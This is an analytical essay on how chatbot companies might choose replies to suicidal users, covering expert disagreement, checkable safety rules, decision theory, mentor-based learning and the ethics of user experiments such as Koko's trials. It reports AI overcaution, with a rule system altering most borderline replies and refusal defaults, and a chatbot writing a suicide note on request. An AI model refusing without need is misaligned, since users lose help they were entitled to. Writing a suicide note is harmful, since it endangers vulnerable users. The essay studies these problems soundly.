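Most companies need a single score for each reply, and the simplest way to get one from several clinicians is to average their estimates. This is often sensible when the clinicians are estimating the same quantity and nobody knows who is most reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel. But averaging can also hide large disagreements. Dr. Lee's and Dr. Novak's estimates average 5.8% for Reply A and 5.4% for Reply B, which makes the choice look almost unimportant, even though each doctor thinks one reply is about three times as dangerous as the other and they disagree about which one.

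Averaging rubric scores can also hide disagreement between experts. In an invented example, a psychiatrist who puts safety first gives 5 to a reply that repeats a referral and 2 to a reply without one. A psychiatrist who worries that users will close the chat gives them 2 and 5. Both replies average 3.5, so training would treat them as equally good, and the chatbot might alternate between them in a way neither psychiatrist would defend. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice nobody has openly made, because the result reflects no actual clinician's approach.

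They recommend that experts state their approach before they rate replies, and that developers record that approach with each rating. A developer could then look for replies that every group accepts. If both psychiatrists gave a 4 to a reply that asks what is keeping the user from calling, that reply would be a better choice than either of the replies they disagree about. Nepal and colleagues found in their audit that chatbots rarely asked this, so companies may have missed some replies that clinicians with different philosophies would support.

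Sometimes no such reply exists, and the company still has to choose. Jafari and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement should lead to more conservative behavior or human review. On a large service, human reviewers could handle only a small share of such conversations. Making the behavior more conservative is not much help when experts disagree about whether another referral is cautious or risky.

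A company can also turn clinical judgment into rules that a computer can check. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology on four of them:

- A reply to a user in crisis, or in a conversation about self-harm, must include a recognized crisis resource.
- A reply to a user with at least moderate distress or impairment must include a referral to a licensed professional.
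- A reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medication.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, a reply must not affirm the behavior or provide a numeric target.

In their system, a language model answers 15 factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the user shows signs of crisis. A text search answers a 16th question, whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Fixed rules then determine whether the system allows the reply, adds a referral or replaces the reply with a standard message. The researchers used software to check every valid combination of answers for contradictions between the rules. If the system blocks a reply, a developer can see which rule and which answers were responsible.

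An automated judge using the same language model and rules was less transparent. Of 65 replies that contained a crisis resource, it flagged 55 as missing one. When asked directly, the model identified the resource in 54 of those 55. On conversations labeled by the trainees, however, the judge wrongly flagged a missing crisis resource in only 28.4% of acceptable cases, compared with 48.1% for the rule-based system.

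The system was also overcautious. When the model can't answer a question, the system defaults to the most severe answer, so it treats uncertain distress as severe. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 500 borderline prompts from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusals. It replaced 16% of replies, added a referral to 72.8%, and left 11.2% unchanged. They conclude that it is not ready for users.

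Rules work best where clinicians agree and the harm is plain. The two trainees agreed closely on medication doses, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88, although few examples involved doses. Their agreement on referrals was only 0.50. A rule can also settle a disputed question without anyone noticing. The system checks each reply separately, so if a company applied the referral rule to every turn, the chatbot would have to recommend a professional again after every refusal for as long as it considered the user distressed. The trainees decided what a single reply should contain without using evidence about repeated recommendations.

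A company could therefore use firm rules against dangerous information and encouragement of self-harm, where waiting for outcome data would be absurd. For contested choices such as repeated referral, it would do better to keep the clinicians' separate views and ask for predictions as well as scores, because outcome data could show that a predicted attempt rate was wrong, unlike a score of 4 out of 5. Dr. Lee's view implies that about 2% of the people who disappear after Reply A attempt suicide within a year, while Dr. Novak's implies 10%. If the company managed to trace a random 100 of these people, it could check which prediction was closer.

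## Choosing a response when the harm cannot be measured

While a company traces those people, other users will keep declining outside help, and the chatbot must answer each of them. It can recommend help again (Reply A) or stop recommending it and continue the conversation (Reply B). Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between options when the data cannot show which is better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes three prominent ones, and we can use the invented log of 2,000 users to illustrate how they differ.

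### Three decision rules

Without assumptions about the untraced users, the company could conclude from that log only that the attempt rate was between 1% and 81% for Reply A and between 1.2% and 71.2% for Reply B. Under the *maximin* rule, the company compares only the worst case for each reply and picks the less bad one, which is Reply B because 71.2% is lower than 81%.

Under *minimax regret*, the company considers how much worse a reply could turn out to be than the alternative. If h(a, s) is the attempt rate under reply a in a possible world s, then

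regret(a, s) = h(a, s) − min_b h(b, s),

where the last term is the rate under the best reply in that world. The company picks the reply whose largest regret in any possible world is smallest. For Reply A, the largest regret occurs if its rate is 81% and B's is only 1.2%, a gap of 79.8 percentage points. For Reply B, it occurs if B's rate is 71.2% and A's is 1%, a gap of 70.2 points. The company again picks B.

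The third rule is to choose the reply with the best expected result under a prior. Suppose the company gives Dr. Lee's World 1 a probability of q and Dr. Novak's World 2 a probability of 1 − q. The expected attempt rates are

Reply A: 2.6q + 9.0(1 − q)

Reply B: 8.2q + 2.6(1 − q),

so A is better if q is above about 53%. The choice depends entirely on how much the company trusts Dr. Lee, which the log cannot settle.

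Both cautious rules choose B mostly because the company traced 300 of B's users and only 200 of A's, which leaves A with more missing outcomes that could all be suicide attempts. This is a bad reason to choose B. The table shows what happens if the number of traced users changes but the attempt rates among them stay at 5% for A and 4% for B.

| Users traced per 1,000 | Range for A | Range for B | Largest regret, A | Largest regret, B |
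|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 200, B 300 (the log) | 1 to 81% | 1.2 to 71.2% | 79.8 | 70.2 |
| A 250, B 250 | 1.25 to 76.25% | 1 to 76% | 75.25 | 74.75 |
| A 300, B 200 | 1.5 to 71.5% | 0.8 to 80.8% | 70.7 | 79.3 |

With equal tracing, B's advantage in regret shrinks from 9.6 points to half a point. If the company traces more of A's users, both rules favor A, even though A still has the higher attempt rate among the people whose outcomes are known.

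Maximin treats every untraced user as having attempted suicide. With two replies, minimax regret picks the one whose range has the lower midpoint, which amounts to assuming that half of the untraced users did. Both rates are far too high, and both rules penalize a reply for every user the company loses track of. A reply that keeps people writing therefore has an advantage under either rule, whether or not the extra conversation helps them.

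Manski also considers a planner who can give different people different treatments. Minimax regret then leads to a split, with a share of

79.8 / (79.8 + 70.2) = 53.2%

of users receiving Reply B and the rest receiving A. The largest regret falls to 37.3 points, because at least some users get the better reply in every possible world. A language model already chooses its replies with certain probabilities, so a company could easily arrange this. But Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often prevent such a split. It also guarantees that about half of the users get the worse reply.

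Even a company that accepts one of these principles may not get a clear answer. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study rules for deciding from limited data whether to replace the status quo. They prove that when the data leave open which policy is better, maximin requires keeping the status quo whatever the data show. They also prove that in that case no rule can be replaced by one that does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. If enough remains open, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret. All of these rules sometimes choose at random, and they can lead to different policies from the same data.

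For a chatbot company, the status quo is whatever the previous version did, which may never have been shown to be safe. Ordinary significance tests also favor it. The sample sizes calculated earlier allowed a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and a 20% risk of missing a real improvement. Manski objects that the theory of testing gives no reason to tolerate the second mistake more than the first. Unlike regret, the tests also don't account for how much harm each mistake would do.

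### What a range from experts adds

Clinicians can narrow the ranges without claiming to know the exact risk among untraced users. Suppose they agree that, for each reply, this risk is between a third and three times the risk among traced users. The attempt rate is then between about 2.3 and 13% for Reply A and between 2.1 and 9.6% for Reply B. The largest regret is 10.9 percentage points for A and 7.3 for B, so B is still the better choice under both cautious rules.

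B is now the choice mainly because fewer of its traced users attempted suicide, which is a better reason than before. B would still be the choice if the company had traced 300 of A's users and 200 of B's, because the largest regrets would then be 10.1 points for A and 7.7 for B.

But the ranges overlap, so B could still be the more dangerous reply. Dr. Lee and Dr. Novak could both accept the clinicians' range, because each doctor's beliefs about the untraced users fall within it. To show that B is better, the clinicians would have to know that the untraced users' risk was between about 0.87 and 1.15 times the traced users' risk. They probably couldn't know this so precisely without tracing more people.

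The choice also depends on using the same range of relative risk for both replies. Suppose the clinicians shared Dr. Lee's view that people who disappear tend to do well after Reply A and badly after Reply B. They might then put the relative risk between a third and one for A, and between one and three for B. The attempt rates would be 2.3 to 5% for A and 4 to 9.6% for B, and both cautious rules would favor A.

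Stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions, a tradeoff Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." A company that chose B based on the shared range could not claim to have found the safer reply. It could still reasonably defend its decision, provided it published the range and admitted that a different range would have led to A.

### Learning from a mentor

A company could have the chatbot ask a person what to do in difficult cases instead of choosing a rule in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes when this can work. In the paper's model, a learner faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

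The payoff in round t, written μₜ, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The learner tries to maximize

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. Most learning theory adds payoffs together, so a learner can make up for a bad round later. With a product it cannot. A learner that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

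Regret here is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. The learner succeeds if both its expected regret and the share of rounds in which it needs the mentor approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, a learner cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it queries the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. Its regret can approach 1, the worst possible value, even when the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner find the right action in another. There are too many sections for the learner to ask about most of them, so it often has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a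 small risk, but the learner makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

The learner can succeed under two further conditions. One is *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

| μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, m(x) the mentor's action in x, and L a constant. The loss from copying is at most L times the distance between the two situations. The other condition is that the mentor's behavior belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes are recoverable.

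The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy picked at random according to these weights. But it asks the mentor for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be.

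*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also do its job well. To see the difficulty, suppose a learner has two unlabeled actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It cannot find out which is which by trying both, because it cannot undo its first choice. With a mentor, and under conditions similar to those of the earlier result, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's and it needs help less and less often, even though it never sees a reward.

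### What a mentor could do for a chatbot

A method that learns without seeing outcomes could be useful for conversations about suicide, but it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor, so the learner inherits the mentor's mistakes. A chatbot mentored by Dr. Lee would learn to repeat referrals. In World 2, 9.0% of its users would attempt suicide, compared with 2.6% under Reply B. The chatbot's regret would still be zero, because Dr. Lee would have done the same.

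Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is trivial if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, and they want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe. On a large chatbot service, even an excellent clinician could not meet that standard. At the invented rate of 200 deaths per 100,000 users a year, the chance that none of 10,000 users dies is about two in a billion. The product of the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe is then almost zero, so even a reckless chatbot would have almost no regret. Both papers also prove a version that adds up the irreparable damage instead of multiplying these chances. That version would still be informative for a chatbot company, but it also compares the chatbot only with the mentor.

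The theory assumes a single mentor with a fixed policy. A company would probably employ many clinicians, and clinicians often disagree about the same reply. If they took turns answering the chatbot's questions, its behavior might depend on who was working when it asked. The company could write a policy for all of them to follow, but it would have to settle the dispute over repeated referrals before the chatbot asked its first question.

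Deciding which cases are familiar is also difficult. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the system would have to treat the two spots as very different. Text has many such jumps. "I feel calm now" can mean that a crisis has passed or that someone has decided to die. To tell the two apart, the system would need a measure of similarity that reflects what happens to users, and the company lacks that information. The 2025 paper calls reliable detection of unfamiliar cases a major open problem and describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use.

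Even perfect detection would not make the chatbot ask questions where knowledge is missing. Users frequently decline referrals, often in much the same words. After a few hundred queries, this would be one of the situations most familiar to the chatbot, and it would stop asking, even though nobody had learned anything more about whether the mentor's answer was right.

The number of queries could also be enormous. In the 2025 paper, the limit on queries grows in proportion to

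T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out the constants, a million rounds with 10 features would allow queries in about 53% of rounds, and with 1,000 features in 99%. The researchers themselves call these limits "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could reduce them considerably.

If each of the 1.35 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT prompted one query that took a clinician ten minutes to answer, the work would require about 5,600 full-time clinicians. The model also doesn't include waiting time, since the mentor answers before the learner acts. A user in crisis might close the app after several minutes without a reply. Someone who learns that a stranger is reading might stop being honest, or might be relieved that a person is there.

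An earlier experiment with human oversight had similar limits. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch AI agents learn three Atari games and block any action that would cause a chosen "catastrophe". After about four and a half hours, a program trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in two of the games, but in the third, where catastrophes were more varied, it only reduced them by a factor of 50. The researchers had to slow the games down so that the person could keep up, and they estimated that some other games would take years of human time.

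They also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. A chatbot about to reveal dangerous information fits this condition, because a reviewer can recognize the problem and block the reply. But when a chatbot makes repeated referrals, no reviewer can tell which one will make someone leave and later attempt suicide.

### When in doubt, refer or refuse

Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application altogether if no safe mentor exists. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a simple default of referring users in crisis to human help and declining to discuss the subject further.

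This default has serious arguments in its favor. A chatbot that refuses can't give dangerous instructions or write a suicide note on the third request, as ChatGPT did for Sophie Rottenberg. It refers users to people who can visit or stay with them. A fixed response is also easier to test than an open conversation, which matters because a single flaw in a model can affect a great many users. Finally, the default doesn't require the company to show that its chatbot is good at supporting suicidal people, which no company has done.

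But the company can't avoid this use of its chatbot once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts. If a surgical robot stays switched off, the patient still has a surgeon, but a user whose chatbot refuses to talk may have nobody. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion piece by a law professor and a law student, argue that pushing the 988 crisis line at the first mention of distress, or ending the conversation abruptly, can cause shame and deepen hopelessness. They note that Question, Persuade, Refer, a widely known suicide prevention protocol, puts trust and open dialogue before the offer of help. In their view, laws that hold companies liable for suicides encourage blunt responses that reduce legal risk but are worse for the user.

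Their evidence that chatbots help is weak. They cite the Replika survey described earlier and another in which 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither shows that withdrawing a chatbot leads to suicide attempts. The evidence also only partly supports their prediction about companies. The chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues nearly always referred users at once, as predicted, but newer versions gave up sooner.

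To undermine refusal as a safe default, Miers and Yeh need only argue that withdrawal might do harm, and the default's defenders have no outcome data to rule that out. Miers and Yeh also want lawmakers to consider a liability shield, which requires a much stronger argument. Even if refusal can be harmful, the threat of lawsuits may still be necessary to make companies prevent other kinds of harm.

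Whether refusal does harm also depends on what it is compared with. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm as a worse outcome than the same person would have had under a baseline action. In their medical examples, the baseline is usually a milder treatment, such as medication instead of surgery. With a suicidal user, it is less clear whether refusing or continuing to talk is the milder response. If the company chooses refusal as the baseline, it will count as harmed the people who attempt suicide because the chatbot kept talking, whereas if it chooses continuing, it will count those who do so because the chatbot stopped.

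Even complete outcome data would not show exactly how many people each choice harms, because nobody receives both replies. Suppose that 4% of users attempt suicide after a refusal and 4% after a continued conversation (invented numbers). These might be people who would make an attempt either way, in which case the choice harms nobody. Or refusal might lead 4% of users to attempt suicide and prevent attempts by a different 4%. Li and colleagues assume how closely a person's two possible outcomes are related, and they recommend trying a range of assumptions because the data can't show which is right.

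The cautious decision rules don't support refusal either. Suppose a company had also tried refusing 1,000 users, traced only 50 of them because most left at once, and found 3 attempts. Depending on what the other 950 did, the attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 95.3%, so both maximin and minimax regret would rank refusal last. The missing data would be a poor reason to reject refusal, just as the tracing gap was a poor reason to prefer Reply B. But a company can't call refusal the cautious choice simply because it knows less about what happens afterwards.

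A chatbot can refuse by declining a request, such as one for a suicide note or information about suicide methods, or by withdrawing from the conversation. A company can adopt firm rules for declining such requests before it has outcome data, but the case for withdrawing is much weaker. The company can therefore train its chatbot to decline dangerous requests every time and still ask whether the user is safe, listen, and offer to help them reach someone.

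## The ethics of experiments on users at risk

A company that cannot tell which of two replies is safer could assign them to users at random and track both groups. Doctors test treatments for life-threatening illnesses this way, under rules about when they may assign treatments at random. Technology companies also run randomized tests, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they rarely follow the same rules.

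### Equipoise

A doctor who knows that one treatment is better has a duty to offer it, so they cannot enroll a patient in a trial that might assign the other. A trial is permissible only under *equipoise*, real uncertainty or disagreement about which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) asks whose uncertainty counts.

The older view, which Freedman calls *theoretical equipoise*, requires the investigator to consider the evidence for the two treatments exactly balanced. A hunch is enough to upset this balance, and so are the results from the first two patients, which count as much toward the final conclusion as those from the last two. Under this standard, hardly any trial could start, let alone finish. Freedman's alternative, *clinical equipoise*, requires only that expert clinicians honestly disagree. An investigator may strongly prefer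 one treatment, as long as they recognize that competent colleagues prefer the other. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) describes these as the two most influential accounts of when a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial.

Freedman sets two conditions for an ethical trial. Clinical equipoise must exist at the start, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle the dispute. The trial should end once the evidence is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew it would still favor the losing treatment.

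Repeating a referral after a refusal probably meets the first condition. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues could easily have disagreed about it. Clinicians can also support a trial even if they prefer one treatment. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a survey of clinicians in Pakistan about a trial of talking therapy for young people who self-harm. The clinicians agreed that a randomized trial was needed, although some preferred a particular treatment.

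The second condition is much harder for a chatbot company to meet. The invented log of 2,000 users came from random assignment, but it was still consistent with two opposite worlds because most of the outcomes were missing. A real trial missing that many outcomes would put users at risk without being able to resolve the experts' disagreement, so it would be unethical by Freedman's standard however strong that disagreement was. A trial that recorded only helpline clicks would have the same defect, because the experts disagree about what happens to people afterwards.

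### Informed consent and product testing

*Informed consent* means that a researcher explains a study's purpose, risks and alternatives, and that a person who can understand the explanation freely agrees to take part. Freedman would tell patients that experts disagree. Investigators with a strong preference based on more than a hunch might also have to disclose it. A patient then has the right to decline simply because they trust their own doctor's judgment.

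Whether a company has to ask for consent depends partly on whether its test counts as research. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. They mainly cover government-funded studies, while separate rules cover trials of products such as drugs. An ethics committee called an *institutional review board* reviews such studies in advance and can waive consent in some cases where the risk is minimal. These rules usually don't apply when a company compares two versions of its product to improve it. Hospitals make a similar distinction when they call an internal project "quality improvement". *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that randomization alone may not turn an evaluation into research.

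This distinction depends on a test's purpose and funding, and neither is a good guide to its danger. If a university and a company randomized the same two replies, users would face the same risk in both tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users in A/B tests are not asked for consent and rarely know about the test. It describes the risk as minimal in most cases. For sensitive topics, it suggests that researchers use a platform where they can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards. Explaining afterwards is a poor substitute for consent when the outcome being studied is death, because users who die cannot receive the explanation.

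### The argument for randomizing

The case for experiments on replies to suicidal users runs as follows:

- Every model update already changes what users in crisis receive.
- Without a comparison, nobody learns which version is better for them.
- Where experts disagree about two replies, neither is known to be worse.
- A company may therefore choose at random between replies that experts consider acceptable.

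The claim about updates is true. Newer chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues stopped referring users sooner, and users had no say in the change. But this shows only that a careful experiment need not be worse than an untested release, and both could be wrong. An experiment can also add a risk. A company worried about a new reply can normally withdraw it the same day, but during a trial it has a reason to keep using it until the results are conclusive.

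Companies also need a comparison, because one can conclude little from trends before and after a change, as the long dispute over antidepressant warnings shows. But a company learns from a comparison only if it finds out what happened to the users in it, so this part of the argument supports experiments only by companies that invest in follow-up.

The company may have evidence that one reply is worse even when outside experts disagree about it. For example, its internal data might show that users who got a third referral were twice as likely to write later about a suicide attempt, while clinicians who had never seen the data went on disagreeing in good faith. Freedman's test refers to clinicians who know the results, so a company should show its internal evidence to outside experts before it relies on their disagreement. It should also ask them about particular groups of users. Clinicians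 who disagree about how to answer a passive wish to be dead may agree about how to answer someone who intends to act tonight, and the company could then randomize only the first kind of conversation.

Freedman considers it unethical to test a treatment that no expert supports, which rules out any experiment in which one group receives encouragement or dangerous information. Even when experts approve of both replies, a trial can cause unexpected harm, as may have happened in the large trial of online skills training. Both groups also need the same response to an emergency, because a company that reads a message about an attempt in progress must not choose that user's treatment at random.

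Commercial interest affects choices that users never see. The company decides which replies to compare, which outcome to measure and when to stop, and it may prefer the reply that keeps people using the app. It can also choose not to publish unfavorable results. These problems would be smaller if outsiders controlled the protocol and the company committed to publishing the results, but product testing would then lose much of the speed that makes it attractive.

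Consent is the most difficult issue. A person in crisis may be unable to consider an explanation of a trial properly, and a consent form may make them close the app. A company could avoid part of this problem by asking people when they open an account, or in their settings, whether they would take part in safety research. Those who agreed might differ from other users, so the results might not apply to everyone. Many people might also have forgotten their answer by the time it mattered, but they would at least have given it while calm.

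The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its last line suggests. It can justify randomizing users between replies if well-informed outside experts are willing to defend each reply, the users agreed in advance, and the trial can measure what happened to them. It does not justify testing replies on people in crisis more generally.

### Why people object to comparisons

Many people dislike such experiments even when they would accept either option on its own. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Each participant read that the director prints the precautions on doctors' badges, hangs up posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other.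 On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment. Health care professionals responded similarly.

The descriptions did not mention consent. In four studies, the researchers classified people's reasons. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that patients had not agreed or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although patients had no more choice about the policy. Also, 24% complained that the experiment treated people as guinea pigs or played with their lives. Some participants thought that experts already knew the right answer or should know it.

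*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to a randomly assigned dessert that contains one or the other, even if none of them minds experiments. A fair test would compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues simulated this comparison for seven of the scenarios. The experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the less-liked options 3.44, so the simulation showed no sign of aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues also argue that, in the hospital scenario, only participants who read about the experiment learn that the director is withholding an available safety measure from some patients.

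Meyer's group then had each participant rate the experiment and both policies. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, report that in four of five scenarios people rated the experiment below even their own less-preferred policy. Of the 1,955 participants, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which answers the dessert objection. Opinion was divided, though, as 37% ranked the experiment best.

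Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis concluded in 2023 that experiment aversion is "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the group's direct replication had found the aversion. The aversion did not appear consistently in six altered versions, but those changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. On balance, a sizable minority seems to object to experiments as such, and its size depends on the setting and the wording.

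These objections can lead organizations to make changes without testing them. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies find it easier to launch a program with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers can study it. A chatbot company has the same incentive, because a silent update attracts less criticism than an experiment. Meyer (2019) argues in a lecture that organizations with captive audiences often have a duty to test what they impose on people.

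These findings don't show that wanting to be asked is irrational, since a user could consistently want a say in both untested updates and experiments. The studies also concerned badges, blood pressure drugs and retirement plans, and people may have stronger reasons to object when the participants are suicidal.

### Koko's randomized trials

Koko, an online service where people in distress support one another, has randomized users in crisis at least twice. The first trial tested a way to respond when someone sees a referral and does not plan to use it, a situation that Nepal and colleagues later examined.

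*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes how Koko assigned 39,450 people to two groups as they signed up over six weeks in 2017. Software then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing uncertain cases. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The 805 in the comparison group then continued as usual. Koko asked the 775 in the other group how likely they were to use the services, and those who gave any answer but "very likely" could choose what was holding them back and read a short reply. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

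Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services. Koko sent a follow-up question after five hours, and 652 people (41.3%) responded. Among them, reported use of the services was 23% higher in the group that had received the extra questions and replies.

This is useful evidence that asking about obstacles works better than leaving people with a list. But it comes from self-reports by fewer than half of the participants, typically about 11 hours after they saw the list, and people at high risk were slightly less likely to respond. Among responders who had told Koko that they were not in crisis, 40.7% reported using a crisis service. The researchers think this suggests that some had denied a real crisis, but some may also have overstated their use of services.

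Koko treated the trial as part of its continuing quality improvement. Users had accepted terms that allowed Koko to collect their posts and share them for research. The service was anonymous and did not record ages, but the average age in a separate survey of its users was 18, so some participants were probably minors.

The later trial caused the controversy. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) studied 374 people aged 18 to 25 whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis and sent to Koko. Half received the number of a crisis line. The other half got a one-minute exercise that asked what had upset them, how they might cope and whom they could talk to. The exercise produced a safety plan to save as a screenshot, and its last page also explained how to reach a crisis line.

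Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen more in the exercise group. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.67, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to fairly large. Participants given the exercise were also twice as likely to report using the resources they had received (78% against 39%). This result is hard to interpret because the groups received different resources, and looking again at a saved safety plan is much easier than calling a stranger.

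### The dispute over consent

Participants in the later trial had agreed to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which allowed Koko to use their data for research. But they agreed when the researchers considered them at risk, and few people read such terms even when calm. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the study "completely, horribly unethical" because it tested an unproven method on people who might be suicidal.

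Stony Brook University's review board had classified the university's part as "not human subjects research". Jessica Schleider, a Stony Brook psychologist and co-author, explained that Koko had designed and run the study, while her team had only analyzed data without names. This may be a correct reading of the rules, but it meant that the board judged the analysis and not the part that could affect participants, which took place at Koko.

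Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, replied that an extra consent step at that moment would have made many people leave before they reached any help. He also said that review boards sometimes waive consent for good reasons, and that social media companies do too little for users at risk. He hoped that open results would persuade these companies to offer more than a phone number. When asked whether the experiment had been transparent to its participants, he said he needed more time to think about it.

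Morris may well be right that a consent form would drive people away, but Koko could have shown everyone the crisis line first and asked about research afterwards. The 2017 trial had already put the list of services before the experimental part. In the later trial, people assigned to the exercise saw crisis line information only on the last page, so anyone who quit halfway may have missed it.

Caplan's objection also applies to the usual response, since showing people a helpline number has little evidence behind it either. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute made a stronger criticism. He pointed out that the study had no protection for people who felt worse because of the interaction, and asked whether any participant had later died by suicide. A ten-minute follow-up is too short to find that out. Morris said that Koko had looked at longer-term effects, and noted that the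 usual response involves no follow-up.

### Koko's use of GPT-3

In a separate project in October 2022, Koko tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Many critics of the test were reacting to a misleading post about it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* explains that people writing to others on the service could have the model draft a message, then edit, send or reject it. About 4,000 people took part, and the test produced 30,000 messages. Recipients rated them higher than messages that people had written alone, and response times fell by half. Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile" to Morris.

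Morris had written on Twitter that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. He later said that "people" referred to himself and his team, that Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each message carried a label naming Koko Bot as co-writer. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, a newsletter item, nevertheless describes the users as lacking explicit knowledge or consent. Telling users that a bot co-wrote a message does not amount to getting their consent to a test.

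No review board approved the test. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that companies in this field often don't publish failed experiments. The test did not assign users at random, so it could not show an effect on them, and its high ratings measured only approval.

### A trial with suicidal inpatients

Researchers can obtain consent for a randomized trial of a digital treatment from people at very high risk. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* (Bryan, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 339 adults in six US psychiatric units between April 2022 and April 2024. All had been hospitalized for a suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts with intent.

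One group received an app with 12 lessons in cognitive behavioral therapy for suicide prevention, delivered partly by a chatbot. The other received a similar-looking app with safety planning and general information. Both groups also got usual care. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had which app.

The study had extensive safeguards. An ethics board approved it, and researchers excluded anyone whose mental state prevented them from giving consent. Each participant named two verifiable emergency contacts. Interviewers planned to call seven times over two years to ask about suicide attempts and other health problems. An independent board monitored the results.

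| | Therapy app | Comparison app |
|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 168 | 171 |
| Patients with at least one follow-up | 127 | 139 |
| Of these, patients who attempted suicide | 20 (15.7%) | 11 (7.9%) |
| Deaths by suicide | 0 | 1 |
| Average change in suicidal thoughts by week 24 (scale of 0 to 38) | −17.4 | −14.7 |

The team had planned for a 62% lower rate of attempts with the therapy app. Instead, the rate was twice the comparison group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 4.19 times. Chance could explain the difference, but the result makes a large benefit on this measure very unlikely.

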